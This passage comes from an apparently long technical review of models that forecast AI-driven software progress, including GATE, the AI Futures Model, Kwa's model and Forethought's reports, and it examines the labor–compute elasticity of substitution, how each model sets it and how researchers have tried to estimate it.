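Here Tᵢ is the amount of work people and AI together do on task i. The default ρ is −0.65 (σ = 0.61), and users can choose anything from −5 (σ = 0.17) to −0.2 (σ = 0.83). The default is based on a 2019 study by Knoblach and co-authors that estimates the long-run, economy-wide σ at between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI converted both ends of that range to ρ and averaged them. The average is −0.69 rather than −0.65, but the difference is small given the width of the range.

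This ρ affects software progress only indirectly. A more negative value slows economic growth as AI automates the economy, leaving less output to spend on research and chips. Like Tadepalli's nearly identical value, it doesn't measure the trade-off between researchers and experiments.

GATE also lets users set how much extra compute for running a model makes up for a smaller training run. By default, a hundredfold increase in running compute replaces a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit. Both inputs are compute, so this setting doesn't show how well labor replaces experiments either.

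GATE has two extreme cases for what happens to workers displaced by AI. In the default, people whose tasks AI takes over move without friction to the remaining tasks. In the other, each worker can do only one task. The table shows how far the labor input T could rise at ρ = −0.65 if AI labor on the automated tasks were unlimited and the human workforce stayed the same size.

| Share of tasks automated | Limit on T if workers can't move | Limit on T if workers move freely |
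|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 35 | 345 |
| 99% | about 1,200 | about 119,000 |

At 90 percent automation, free movement puts ten times as many people on each remaining task, so the limit is ten times as high. ρ is the same in both columns, but a modeler who saw output respond weakly to automation, and didn't know that workers were stuck in their old tasks, might wrongly conclude that the tasks were poor substitutes. GATE doesn't yet include cases between the two extremes, such as workers who retrain over several years, but Epoch AI plans to add them. Epoch AI expects the choice between the two extremes to have only a modest effect on the overall path of growth.

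### The AI Futures Model

The forecasting group behind the AI Futures Model previously counted only labor as an input to software progress. When it added experiment compute in December 2025, this pushed its forecast for a superhuman AI coder back by about a year, as the AI Futures Project reports. The new model goes from AI coders to faster research in six steps:

1. On each coding task, labor is the number of human coders plus the AI labor that automation compute can supply. AI supplies nothing until effective compute reaches the level that the task requires. After that, each chip supplies more and more labor as effective compute grows.
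2. A CES function with ρ = −2 (σ = 0.33) combines the tasks into total coding labor, L.
3. Raising L to the power 0.5 gives serial coding labor. This means that a hundred coders working in parallel achieve as much as one coder working ten times as fast.
4. A second CES function, with a median ρ of −0.155 (σ = 0.87), combines serial coding labor with experiment compute, K, to give experiment throughput:

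   X = [α(K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

5. Multiplying X by research taste gives research effort.
6. Research effort is the research input in the growth law for S. The resulting effective compute determines what AI can do when the cycle repeats.

K is the number of chips the company uses for experiments, which is a fixed percentage of its compute. Better software therefore doesn't increase the number of experiments in step 4, although it does make each AI coder more productive in step 1. The exponent of 0.65 adds diminishing returns, so with unlimited coding labor, ten times as many chips would make experiment throughput about 4.5 times as high.

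The exponents also change the meaning of ρ, because the value −0.155 applies to K^0.65 and L^0.5. For chips and coding labor themselves, σ lies between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on the mix of inputs. A modeler who copies −0.155 into a CES formula without the exponents will get a different model from the calibrated one.

Few people could estimate ρ directly, so the forecasters estimate quantities that are easier to think about and work backward to ρ. Two of these quantities are how much research would slow down if a company had a tenth of its experiment compute, and how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor and the same compute. The 90 percent interval for the second is 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

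Call the pace with unlimited labor M and the slowdown D. M is the maximum speed, α^(1/ρ), so α must equal M^ρ. With a tenth of the compute and the same labor, throughput falls to 1/D, which gives

1/D = [α × 10^(−0.65ρ) + (1 − α)]^(1/ρ)

Replacing α with M^ρ leaves ρ as the only unknown, provided the compute exponent of 0.65 is given.

The midpoint of the interval for M on a logarithmic scale is about 20. At that value, the published median ρ of −0.155 corresponds to α = 0.63 and a slowdown of 2.67. The table starts from this case and changes one judgment at a time.

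| Pace with unlimited coding labor (M) | Slowdown from ten times less compute (D) | α | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.67 | 0.63 | −0.155 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.46 | −1.1 | 0.47 |
| 201 | 2.67 | 0.64 | −0.084 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.41 | −0.30 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 0.83 | −0.062 | 0.94 |

The interval for M alone allows σ to range from 0.47 to 0.92, so quoting ρ to three decimal places makes it look much more certain than the judgment it came from.

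In the last two rows, a bigger slowdown from losing compute leads to a ρ closer to 0, which may seem backward. A bigger slowdown means that compute has a large weight today, so α is high. A high α alone would lower the ceiling on what labor can achieve, so ρ has to move toward 0 to keep that ceiling at 20. More worry about compute therefore doesn't always imply a more negative ρ. Expecting a bigger slowdown from losing chips now moves ρ toward 0, while expecting a lower limit with unlimited labor makes ρ more negative, and a modeler may have both worries.

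When experiment compute is cut to a thirtieth, the formula with α = 0.63 gives 23 percent of the normal pace, close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier guess of 22 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work on the AI Futures Model, so the agreement shows that their views are consistent over time but isn't independent support.

The elasticity between coding tasks matters most before AI can do all of them, and the elasticity between coding labor and compute matters most afterwards. The table shows the most that AI could add at each stage, as a multiple of what the human coders would achieve alone. It uses α = 0.63 and assumes that experiment compute stays fixed, AI supplies unlimited labor on the tasks it can do, and all the human coders move to the rest.

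| Share of coding tasks AI can do | Limit on coding labor (L) | Limit on serial coding labor | Limit on experiment throughput (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 32 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 32 | 2.9 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | 20 |

Automating 90 percent of coding would therefore speed up experiments by a factor of 1.8 at most. The values in the first three rows are low mainly because coding tasks are strongly complementary and because of the penalty for working in parallel. The limited supply of compute sets the ceiling of 20, but throughput would remain far below it even after full automation. With a million times the coding labor, throughput would be only 6.1 times as high.

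In the model's median case, AI multiplies coding labor by 32 at the point where it can replace a company's whole coding staff. By the same calculation as in the second row, experiments then run 1.8 times as fast. A report that AI has made a company's coders 32 times as productive would thus be compatible, in this model, with research going less than twice as fast. (The forecasters themselves suspect that the true multiple at that point will be somewhat below 32, because people can use AI on coding tasks in inefficient ways that the model leaves out.)

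METR (2026), in a July note on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, describes the Cobb-Douglas function as similar to what the AI Futures Project assumes for labor and compute. This is right for moderate increases in labor. With α = 0.63 and the same exponents, a tenfold increase in coding labor gives a throughput of 1.50 at ρ = −0.155 and 1.53 under Cobb-Douglas. A thousandfold increase gives 2.9 and 3.6, respectively. The gap is much larger after a millionfold increase, which gives 6.1 and 13.

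**The compute ceiling does not limit gains from research taste.** Taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, multiplies experiment throughput in step 5, so the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1. Doubling taste therefore doubles research effort no matter how scarce compute is. With unlimited coding labor and a taste of 3.7, research effort would be 74 times its starting level rather than 20. The AI Futures Model thus fixes σ below 1 for the labor of coding experiments but not for taste.

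In the December version, taste among human researchers follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1 and a 99.9th percentile of 3.7. AI taste rises as a power of effective compute. AI systems replace every researcher whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's overall taste is the average across the remaining humans and the AIs that replaced the others. This average rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, then faster once AI has replaced nearly everyone.

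A skeptic who thinks that even superhuman researchers will be stuck waiting for experiments can't express that view in the model by lowering ρ. A lower ρ reduces what extra coders can do, but better taste still multiplies the result. The skeptic would have to slow the growth of AI taste or lower the model's limits on it. An optimist who expects brilliant AI researchers to need far fewer experiments would count that advantage twice by raising ρ if the taste multiplier already covers it.

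How far research taste can improve is uncertain. If the human pattern continued, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would be worth about 50 median researchers with the same experiments, but nobody has observed such a person. The forecasters surveyed 12 people about how taste differs between ordinary and top researchers. The answers suggested that each standard deviation improves taste by about the same proportion in the upper part of the human range as across its whole upper half, which supports the pattern within that range. They provide little evidence about what happens beyond it. The model limits taste, so it eventually levels off.

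**Weak points in the calibration.** The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its guesses about throughput are for human-staffed companies given more or less compute, or unlimited coding labor. The model then applies the resulting formula to AI workforces far larger than any human one. An AI researcher might learn to get the same information from smaller experiments, which would raise throughput in a way the human estimates don't capture. The taste multiplier could represent some of this, but it is hard to say how much.

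The penalty for working in parallel has a similar problem. Human coders duplicate work and spend time in meetings, so an exponent of 0.5 may suit them. Copies of one AI system might coordinate much better. If they lost nothing by working in parallel, a thousandfold increase in coding labor would raise throughput 6.1-fold instead of 2.9-fold, with ρ unchanged. One of the model's developers has agreed that the model would ideally have separate penalties for people and AI. Until it does, a forecaster who expects well-coordinated AI workers should change this exponent rather than ρ.

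The fixed division of compute is another simplification. A company that wanted the fastest progress would move chips between experiments and AI coders until an extra chip helped equally in both uses. The developers considered modeling this but didn't, partly because it was unclear what a company should maximize when it also has to decide when to start its next big training run. Keeping the percentages fixed probably makes extra coders look a little less useful late in a takeoff, since a real company with too many coders would move some of the coders' chips to experiments.

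### The August 2026 update

The forecasters published a revised version of the model in August 2026. The most important change for takeoff is that the model now explicitly simulates the leading company's training runs. The company has to train an AI with a better algorithm before benefiting from it, whereas the earlier version had no such delay. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

The update also raised some estimates of research taste, in response to early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. One parameter, the slope, sets how quickly AI taste improves, and Lifland raised it from 2.1 to 2.3. He also raised the taste of a top researcher relative to a median one from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo kept a slope of 3 and a top-researcher multiplier of 4, because the new results didn't exceed what he already assumed. A third forecaster, contributing estimates for the first time,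 chose a slope of 2.69 and a multiplier of 4.35.

Other revisions change how the model predicts when AI will be able to replace a company's coders. The original extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The new version can also extrapolate AI companies' revenue or how much AI speeds up coding, which is the method the forecasters prefer. These methods change when takeoff starts but not the formula for experiment throughput.

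The announcement reports no change to ρ or to the two judgments used to calculate it, although it mentions minor changes to some other parameters. A modeler can therefore keep using the model's median ρ of −0.155 and its exponents. But compute now limits progress in two places, and ρ describes only one of them. Even if cognitive labor could replace experiments perfectly, the company would still need chips and time to train each new model.

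## Models that set the elasticity to one

Several forecasters avoid choosing ρ by using the Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is 1 (ρ = 0). One percent more labor then always raises research input by (1 − α) percent, however much labor the company already has.

Setting the elasticity to one saves the modeler from estimating a parameter that nobody has measured well. It also avoids the problem with base dates, because α stays the same when the baseline changes. Because the contributions of labor and compute multiply, the modeler can calculate each separately. METR's July note on Anthropic's researchers uses a rule of this kind from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speedup of AI research is (labor speedup)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45. With compute fixed, researchers would need to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research. Tripling compute, which happens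 every year according to the note, multiplies the pace by 1.6.

Cobb-Douglas cannot represent a compute bottleneck that tightens as research labor grows. Under it, tripling compute speeds up research by the same 1.6-fold whether the company has a thousand researchers or a billion. In a CES formula with ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) and α = 0.5, tripling compute also speeds up research 1.6-fold today, but the speedup rises to 2.8-fold once labor has grown a thousandfold. Cobb-Douglas also sets no upper limit on the speed of research.

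### Kwa's timelines model

Thomas Kwa wrote the simplest of the recent models, which METR published in February 2026. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's equation for software progress is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × [H/(1 − f)]^m × C^n

where H is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks AI can do, and C is compute. (Kwa writes α and ζ for the exponents m and n.)

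Kwa assumes that AI does automated tasks so fast that they never hold up the rest. All the humans therefore work on the remaining tasks. If a fraction f of tasks is automated, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labor as before. Cognitive labor is twice its original level at 50 percent automation and 100 times that level at 99 percent. Doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, so the model combines an elasticity of zero between tasks with an elasticity of one between labor and compute.

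In a second equation, f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100 percent but never reaching it. Going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on the simulation.

The labor share, m/(m + n), is between 0.12 and 0.35, and the exponents m and n sum to between 0.8 and 1. Kwa describes these ranges as educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. At their midpoints, m is about 0.21, so the hundredfold increase in labor at 99 percent automation makes research only 2.6 times as fast. Most of the growth in research comes from compute, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

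In the median simulation, AI can do 99 percent of AI research and development in 2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Kwa made several assumptions that delay automation, such as that it is never complete, but says that Cobb-Douglas has the opposite effect.

Kwa reports that Eli Lifland objects to setting ρ to 0, which gives Cobb-Douglas, because progress would be infinite if compute went to infinity while labor stayed constant. The AI Futures Model's plausible range for ρ nevertheless includes 0.

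Kwa first replies that enormous progress from unlimited compute isn't so implausible. Developers with infinite compute might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times. They might then take months to develop algorithms that would take humans billions of years with current compute.

Kwa's reply doesn't fully answer Lifland's objection. Only the first part fits the case Lifland raised, because cognitive labor is no longer constant once superintelligence exists. Kwa's own figure for that case is finite and close to what Lifland's model implies. With the median values from the previous section, unlimited compute and an unchanged coding staff would raise experiment throughput about 600-fold. The two forecasters seem to disagree more about whether a formula should give sensible results at infinity than about what unlimited compute could do.

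Kwa's second reply is stronger. The ratio of effective labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period the model covers, so the choice of formula makes little difference. With the labor share at the midpoint of Kwa's range and compute held fixed, a tenfold increase in labor speeds up research 1.7-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 1.6-fold at ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83). A hundredfold increase speeds it up 3.0-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 2.1-fold at ρ = −0.2. In the slower simulations, where automation reaches 99 percent around 2034, the ratio hardly changes, so σ has little effect.

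But this defense may not hold for a takeoff model, because it depends on labor and compute staying roughly in step. They do so in Kwa's model because compute keeps growing and AI never does all the work. Kwa therefore presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast progress will be afterwards. In a software intelligence explosion, labor might grow a millionfold on fixed hardware. Cobb-Douglas would then give a 26-fold speedup, compared with 3.5-fold at ρ = −0.2.

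### Forethought's two reports on a software intelligence explosion

Forethought published two reports in 2025 about that case, starting from the point where AI has taken over all of AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether progress would then keep accelerating. Their answer depends on the returns parameter r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates because each doubling of software also doubles the AI workforce, which then produces the next doubling in less time.

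The report has no production function for labor and compute, so ρ = 0 enters without appearing in any equation. The assumption becomes visible in the follow-up. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write the growth law as

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × [K^α × L^(1−α)]^λ

leaving out constants and using α for the weight on compute. K is fixed, L grows in proportion to S, and λ discounts research effort for duplicated work. In this model

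r = λ(1 − α)/β

The median estimates are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. Each doubling of software then takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. For r to stay constant as the AI workforce grows, one percent more labor must always have the same effect, (1 − α) percent, and in the CES family this happens only at ρ = 0. With a negative ρ, each further percent of labor adds less than the last, so r falls. Davidson and Houlden say that setting the elasticity to 1 is an important assumption.

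Both reports lower r to account for compute limits. Eth and Davidson start from a best guess of about 1 to 4, based mainly on how fast algorithms improved as the number of researchers grew. They note that compute also grew over those years, so some of the improvement credited to researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. They therefore cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, with the low end applying if progress requires large experiments. In a footnote, they say that a more sophisticated analysis would model researchers and compute as separate inputs.

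Davidson and Houlden make the adjustment in steps:

| Step | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve AI after its main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger clusters, each with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI can automate research | 1.2 |

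Without the two cuts for compute, the same method would give about 2.8. The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and about 60 percent of the simulations start with r above 1.

A lower r poorly approximates a negative ρ, because the two slow progress at different times. A lower r makes every doubling of software harder, including the first, whereas a negative ρ has little effect at first and more as labor grows. A model with a reduced r and σ = 1 may therefore underestimate progress early in an explosion and overestimate it later.

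In Davidson and Houlden's model, r, the returns to software research, declines during each simulation and reaches zero when software hits its physical limits. Those limits are 6 to 16 years of progress away at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could worsen much sooner if large improvements need massive experiments that a company can't run. A modeler could imitate a compute bottleneck by making r decline more steeply, but would need a basis for choosing the slope.

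Compute also affects how much software progress speeds up when the AI workforce first arrives. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast. After the discount for parallel work, this amounts to 231 times the labor, and Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.5 gives a 15-fold speed-up. Estimates from surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

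The table shows which ρ would produce each of these speed-ups from the same increase in labor.

| Initial speed-up | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end) | −1 | 0.50 |
| 8 (median) | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| 15 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 1 |
| 32 (high end) | 0.21 | 1.27 |

The range runs from a severe compute bottleneck to easy substitution. But the model uses this number only to set the starting pace and then goes back to Cobb-Douglas. A modeler who believed that ρ was −0.18 would expect one percent more labor to add only 0.27 percent to research input by this point, instead of 0.5 percent. With λ and β unchanged, r would be 0.66 rather than 1.2, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, since the median r already includes two reductions for compute. Still, the same belief about substitution should affect later progress as well as the starting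 pace.

With these assumptions, Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a roughly 20 percent chance that they would compress at least ten years into one. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

In a note on compute bottlenecks that Forethought released in April 2025, between the two reports, Davidson writes that the first report's value of ρ = 0 is "likely a bit too high" and that he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The August report nevertheless kept Cobb-Douglas.

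### Cobb-Douglas as a long-run assumption

The best argument for σ = 1 concerns the long run. Davidson notes that Cobb-Douglas describes long-run economic growth well, and cites Jones's account of long-run substitution to explain why. He also credits Greenblatt with a thought experiment in which a company has unlimited AI researchers. They could simulate any experiment without separate hardware by doing all of a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. No real company could do this, but the thought experiment suggests that a strict ceiling on what labor can achieve is wrong in principle.

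Eth and Davidson write that over several decades, AI research moved toward methods that use huge amounts of compute, arguably because compute was growing much faster than the number of researchers. They suggest that if AI researchers became abundant while compute stayed fixed, the field might move back toward methods that rely on careful thought. It might even design AI systems by hand instead of training them.

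These arguments all support a high elasticity after a company has reorganized its research. A model that sets σ to 1 from the start assumes that this reorganization takes no time, so the company benefits from new methods on the day its AI workforce arrives, before anyone has developed them.

How much this matters depends on how long the company takes to reorganize. Suppose the 231-fold increase in labor would speed up research 15-fold after the reorganization, but only twofold before it (ρ = −1). If reorganizing took six months, the company would make as much software progress in that time as it used to make in a year. The Cobb-Douglas model would predict more than seven years' worth, even without any further acceleration. If reorganizing took two weeks, the model would overestimate progress by only about half a year's worth.

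The delay might be longer than the days or weeks Davidson suggests. Human researchers took decades to move toward compute-heavy methods, and new methods need testing. If those tests use a lot of compute, the compute shortage that makes reorganization worthwhile would also slow it down.

An elasticity of one is easier to defend when AI labor arrives gradually. In Kwa's model, automation spreads over years, which gives companies time to adapt their methods. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI's contribution builds up to its full size over five years. The chance of compressing ten years of progress into one rose from 17 to 32 percent, but they attribute this to that version's higher r and more distant software limits.

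A modeler can't represent a temporary delay just by choosing a lower initial speed-up. In Davidson and Houlden's model, halving the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion take twice as long, but a company that needed six months to reorganize would move at the faster pace afterwards.

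## Estimating the elasticity

Nobody has measured σ for AI research directly. The cleanest test would be to multiply a company's research staff while holding its experiment compute fixed, and no company is known to have tried it. Forecasters instead borrow estimates from other industries, study what AI companies buy, survey researchers, or look at how fast AI has improved. Their estimates range from about zero to above 2, partly because the methods measure different things.

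### Borrowing from manufacturing

Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7 (ρ = −0.43). Epoch AI used this figure to illustrate how a shortage of compute could stop a software intelligence explosion. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch's researchers say that they know of no good estimate for AI research, but that inputs in other parts of the economy are often complements. They argue that with σ at 0.7, the explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

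Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, isn't sure how Epoch AI arrived at "tenfold". He reconstructs the argument from the maximum speed of progress, which is about 6 times today's pace if ρ is rounded to −0.4. The growth law gives a result closer to Epoch AI's. If AI does all the cognitive labor and compute stays fixed, progress accelerates only while 1% more labor raises research input by more than β%. With σ = 0.7, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, progress accelerates until software efficiency has risen about sevenfold, after which software keeps improving but at a falling rate.

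Epoch AI could have picked a very different value of ρ. Davidson has heard that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15 (σ from 0.45 to 0.87), which puts the maximum speed between about 2 and about 100. He thinks these estimates are too low for AI research, partly because most of them cover short periods. But they match the long-run range that GATE takes from Knoblach and co-authors, so the short periods may matter less than he thinks.

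Davidson's point about extrapolation is stronger. The studies behind these estimates often cover labor-to-capital ratios that vary only about twofold. With α = 0.5, doubling labor raises output 1.38-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 1.41-fold under Cobb-Douglas, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Multiplying labor by a million raises output 5.6-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 1,000-fold under Cobb-Douglas. Davidson adds that, as far as he knows, economists use the CES formula because it is mathematically convenient and have little evidence for its exact shape.

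Manufacturers also have fewer ways to save on equipment by thinking harder. An AI company can try an idea on a small model first, but Davidson sees no clear equivalent for a company that makes washing machines. The manufacturing estimates also reflect firms that hired more workers, not smarter ones. These differences suggest that σ is above 0.7 in AI research, but they don't show how far above.

### What four AI companies bought

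Whitfill and Wu avoid the problem of borrowed numbers by using AI companies' own choices. They start from the rule that a company minimizing its costs uses compute and labor in a ratio proportional to the relative price of labor raised to the power σ. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a straight line:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(α/(1 − α)) + σ ln(w/r)

where w is the cost of a researcher and r is the cost of a unit of compute. The slope of the line is σ.

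AI companies also train and sell models, so not all of their spending goes to research. Whitfill and Wu deal with this by assuming that a company first decides how much research to do, then finds the cheapest mix of compute and staff to do it. They also assume that AI systems contributed no research labor before 2025.

Whitfill and Wu's data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. The paper reports 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the periods it lists add up to 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. Wages are most reliable where DeepMind and OpenAI published their staff costs. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Research compute is the weakest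 variable because they had no direct figures for it and instead divided Epoch AI's estimates of training compute by three.

| | K counts chips | K counts near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Corresponding ρ | 0.61 | None, since σ can't be negative (ρ falls without limit as σ approaches 0) |
| Standard error, clustered by company | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error from simulations | 0.66 | 0.42 |

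Under the first estimate, compute and labor are strong substitutes. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

Taken literally, the two results exclude the elasticities that most forecasters use. With the larger standard errors, the 95 percent interval for the first estimate runs from 1.3 to 3.9, and the interval for the second ends at 0.72. The AI Futures Model's 0.87, Davidson's range of 0.83 to 1 and the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 all fall between the two intervals. However, standard errors of this kind tend to be too small when the data come from only four companies.

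The estimates diverge because chips became much cheaper relative to staff, while training runs grew so fast that an experiment close to full size became more expensive. Over the same period, compute took a growing share of research spending. Buyers who minimize costs spend a larger share on an input that is getting cheaper only if it is a substitute for the other input, and they spend a larger share on an input that is getting more expensive only if it is a complement.

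To get the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu add the size of the training run to the regression:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln(training compute)

K still stands for research compute, set at one third of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Once the regression controls for it on the right, only headcount remains to be explained on the left. The estimate of σ then depends on whether companies with training runs of a given size had fewer employees when compute was relatively cheap. The estimate came out near zero because headcount showed almost no such pattern. The number of near-frontier experiments is constant in these data, so the regression can't measure how companies would respond to a change in that number.

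That is a good reason to give the second estimate little weight, but the first has a problem too. As Whitfill and Wu point out, if a model with plain compute were correct, adding training compute shouldn't change the estimate. They don't choose between the two estimates.

Counting experiments at a fixed capability would lower the estimated σ from 2.58 toward 1. If software efficiency rose as fast as the relative price of chips fell, σ would be about 1.8, and if it rose twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, about 1.5.

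Wages and rental prices may not reflect what companies pay for labor and compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is a constant 40 percent of total pay, but AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares, which have risen enormously in value. The main cost of hiring may also be the time managers spend absorbing new staff, especially at a company that is growing quickly. Some companies get chips through partnerships with investors, perhaps not at market prices, and some may be stockpiling chips for later. These distortions would bias σ if they grow as compute gets cheaper, but not if they stay constant from year to year, because a constant distortion shifts the fitted line without changing its slope.

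The same applies to errors in the amount of compute. This method implies that OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 cost roughly $30 million, but the company reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. This error doesn't affect the estimate of σ if the method always underestimated compute by the same factor. A constant factor seems unlikely, because OpenAI went from publishing research to running one of the world's most popular products.

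Spending shares offer another check on the assumption that companies minimize their costs. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024, or 0.7 times what it spent on research compute. If doubling the staff would speed up research 1.5-fold and doubling the chips only 1.18-fold, a cost-minimizing company would spend about two and a half times as much on staff as on compute. Either those speedup estimates are wrong or OpenAI's spending doesn't reflect what each input is worth. If the spending can be trusted, α, the share of research spending that goes to compute, would be 0.59, which lowers the maximum speed at ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) from 32 to 14. Including stock compensation in staff pay would bring α back down.

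Better data may arrive soon. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the split of research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems one of the biggest unknowns, and ask AI companies to publish it. In a July note on the same work, METR researchers write that the evidence for a bottleneck on experiments, as for several other possible bottlenecks, isn't overwhelming. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Such figures could replace the assumption that research gets a third as much compute as training. To estimate σ, economists would need several years of them, along with prices.

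### Asking researchers

Purchases made before 2025 can't show what a company would do with hundreds of times as much labor, but researchers can try to imagine it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to suppose that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, with each copy as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. They thought this 900-fold increase in cognitive labor might make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

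The table shows each researcher's answer for the shortest period they discussed, and the value of ρ that would produce that answer given 900 times the labor, fixed compute, and α = 0.5. The last column gives their estimates of how much faster experiments would go if the AI workforce ran them at a smaller scale whenever possible.

| Researcher | Progress and time needed | Speed-up | ρ | σ | Gain from smaller experiments |
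|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years | 1.5 | −1.7 | 0.37 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 | −0.56 | 0.64 | More than from fixing all bugs (1.5- to 2-fold) |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 | −0.07 | 0.93 | 10-fold |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years | 10 | −0.20 | 0.83 | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year | 3 | −0.62 | 0.62 | 15–20% |

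The two researchers who expected the most from small experiments also estimated the largest overall speed-ups. Much of the disagreement about σ may therefore depend on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. One interviewee doubted that they can, because some techniques work only at scale. For example, training on human feedback helped GPT-3 but might not have helped GPT-2. Another said that experiments were already queued for compute, so more labor wouldn't greatly speed up research.

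The conversion to ρ is rough because the interviewers told researchers to assume that compute would keep growing at its recent rate. If researchers make ten years of progress in three, they do so without seven years of new chips, while ideas get harder to find. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speed-up over the first three years' worth of progress but only about a threefold speed-up over ten years' worth. Answers about shorter periods are closer to the effect of labor alone, but Researcher 3 gave an overall estimate only for 60 years.

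The conversion also ignores duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden's discount for duplication reduces the 900-fold increase to 231-fold. With that discount, the 20-fold answer implies ρ ≈ 0.08 (σ ≈ 1.08), which makes labor and compute weak substitutes. The elasticities implied by the low answers barely change, because compute already limits progress almost completely in those cases.

Five people from the interviewers' professional networks are a small and biased sample. Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. If so, a broader sample might give smaller speed-ups and lower values of σ.

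Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0 by considering how much unlimited labor could speed up progress with compute held fixed. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible, which excludes values of ρ below about −0.3 (σ = 0.77). He finds a maximum below 30 times somewhat implausible, which excludes values below −0.2 (σ = 0.83). He bases these judgments on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of things a company could do with abundant labor, such as optimizing every part of its software, finding better ideas, designing more informative experiments and stopping failing ones early.

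The ρ inferred from a maximum speed depends on α. A maximum speed of 30 implies ρ = −0.2 if α is 0.5, ρ ≈ −0.35 (σ ≈ 0.74) if α is 0.3, and ρ ≈ −0.10 (σ ≈ 0.91) if α is 0.7. Someone who finds low maximum speeds implausible has a reason to reject very negative values of ρ, but that argument sets no upper limit, at 0 or anywhere else. Davidson bases his upper limit on the long-run success of Cobb-Douglas instead.

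The interviews fit poorly with Davidson's range. At ρ = −0.2, 900 times the labor would speed up research tenfold, and three of the five researchers gave much lower figures. Part of the difference may come from how labor is defined, because the interviewers described copies of existing staff while Davidson's maximum allows for workers far more capable than any human. A modeler who represents skill separately, as the AI Futures Model does with research taste, should therefore put more weight on the interviews. Davidson accepts that a skeptic could argue that the maximum speed is low. The AI Futures Project's interval for unlimited coding labor, 2 to 201 times the normal pace, is wide enough to be consistent with both views.

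### Greenblatt's argument from history

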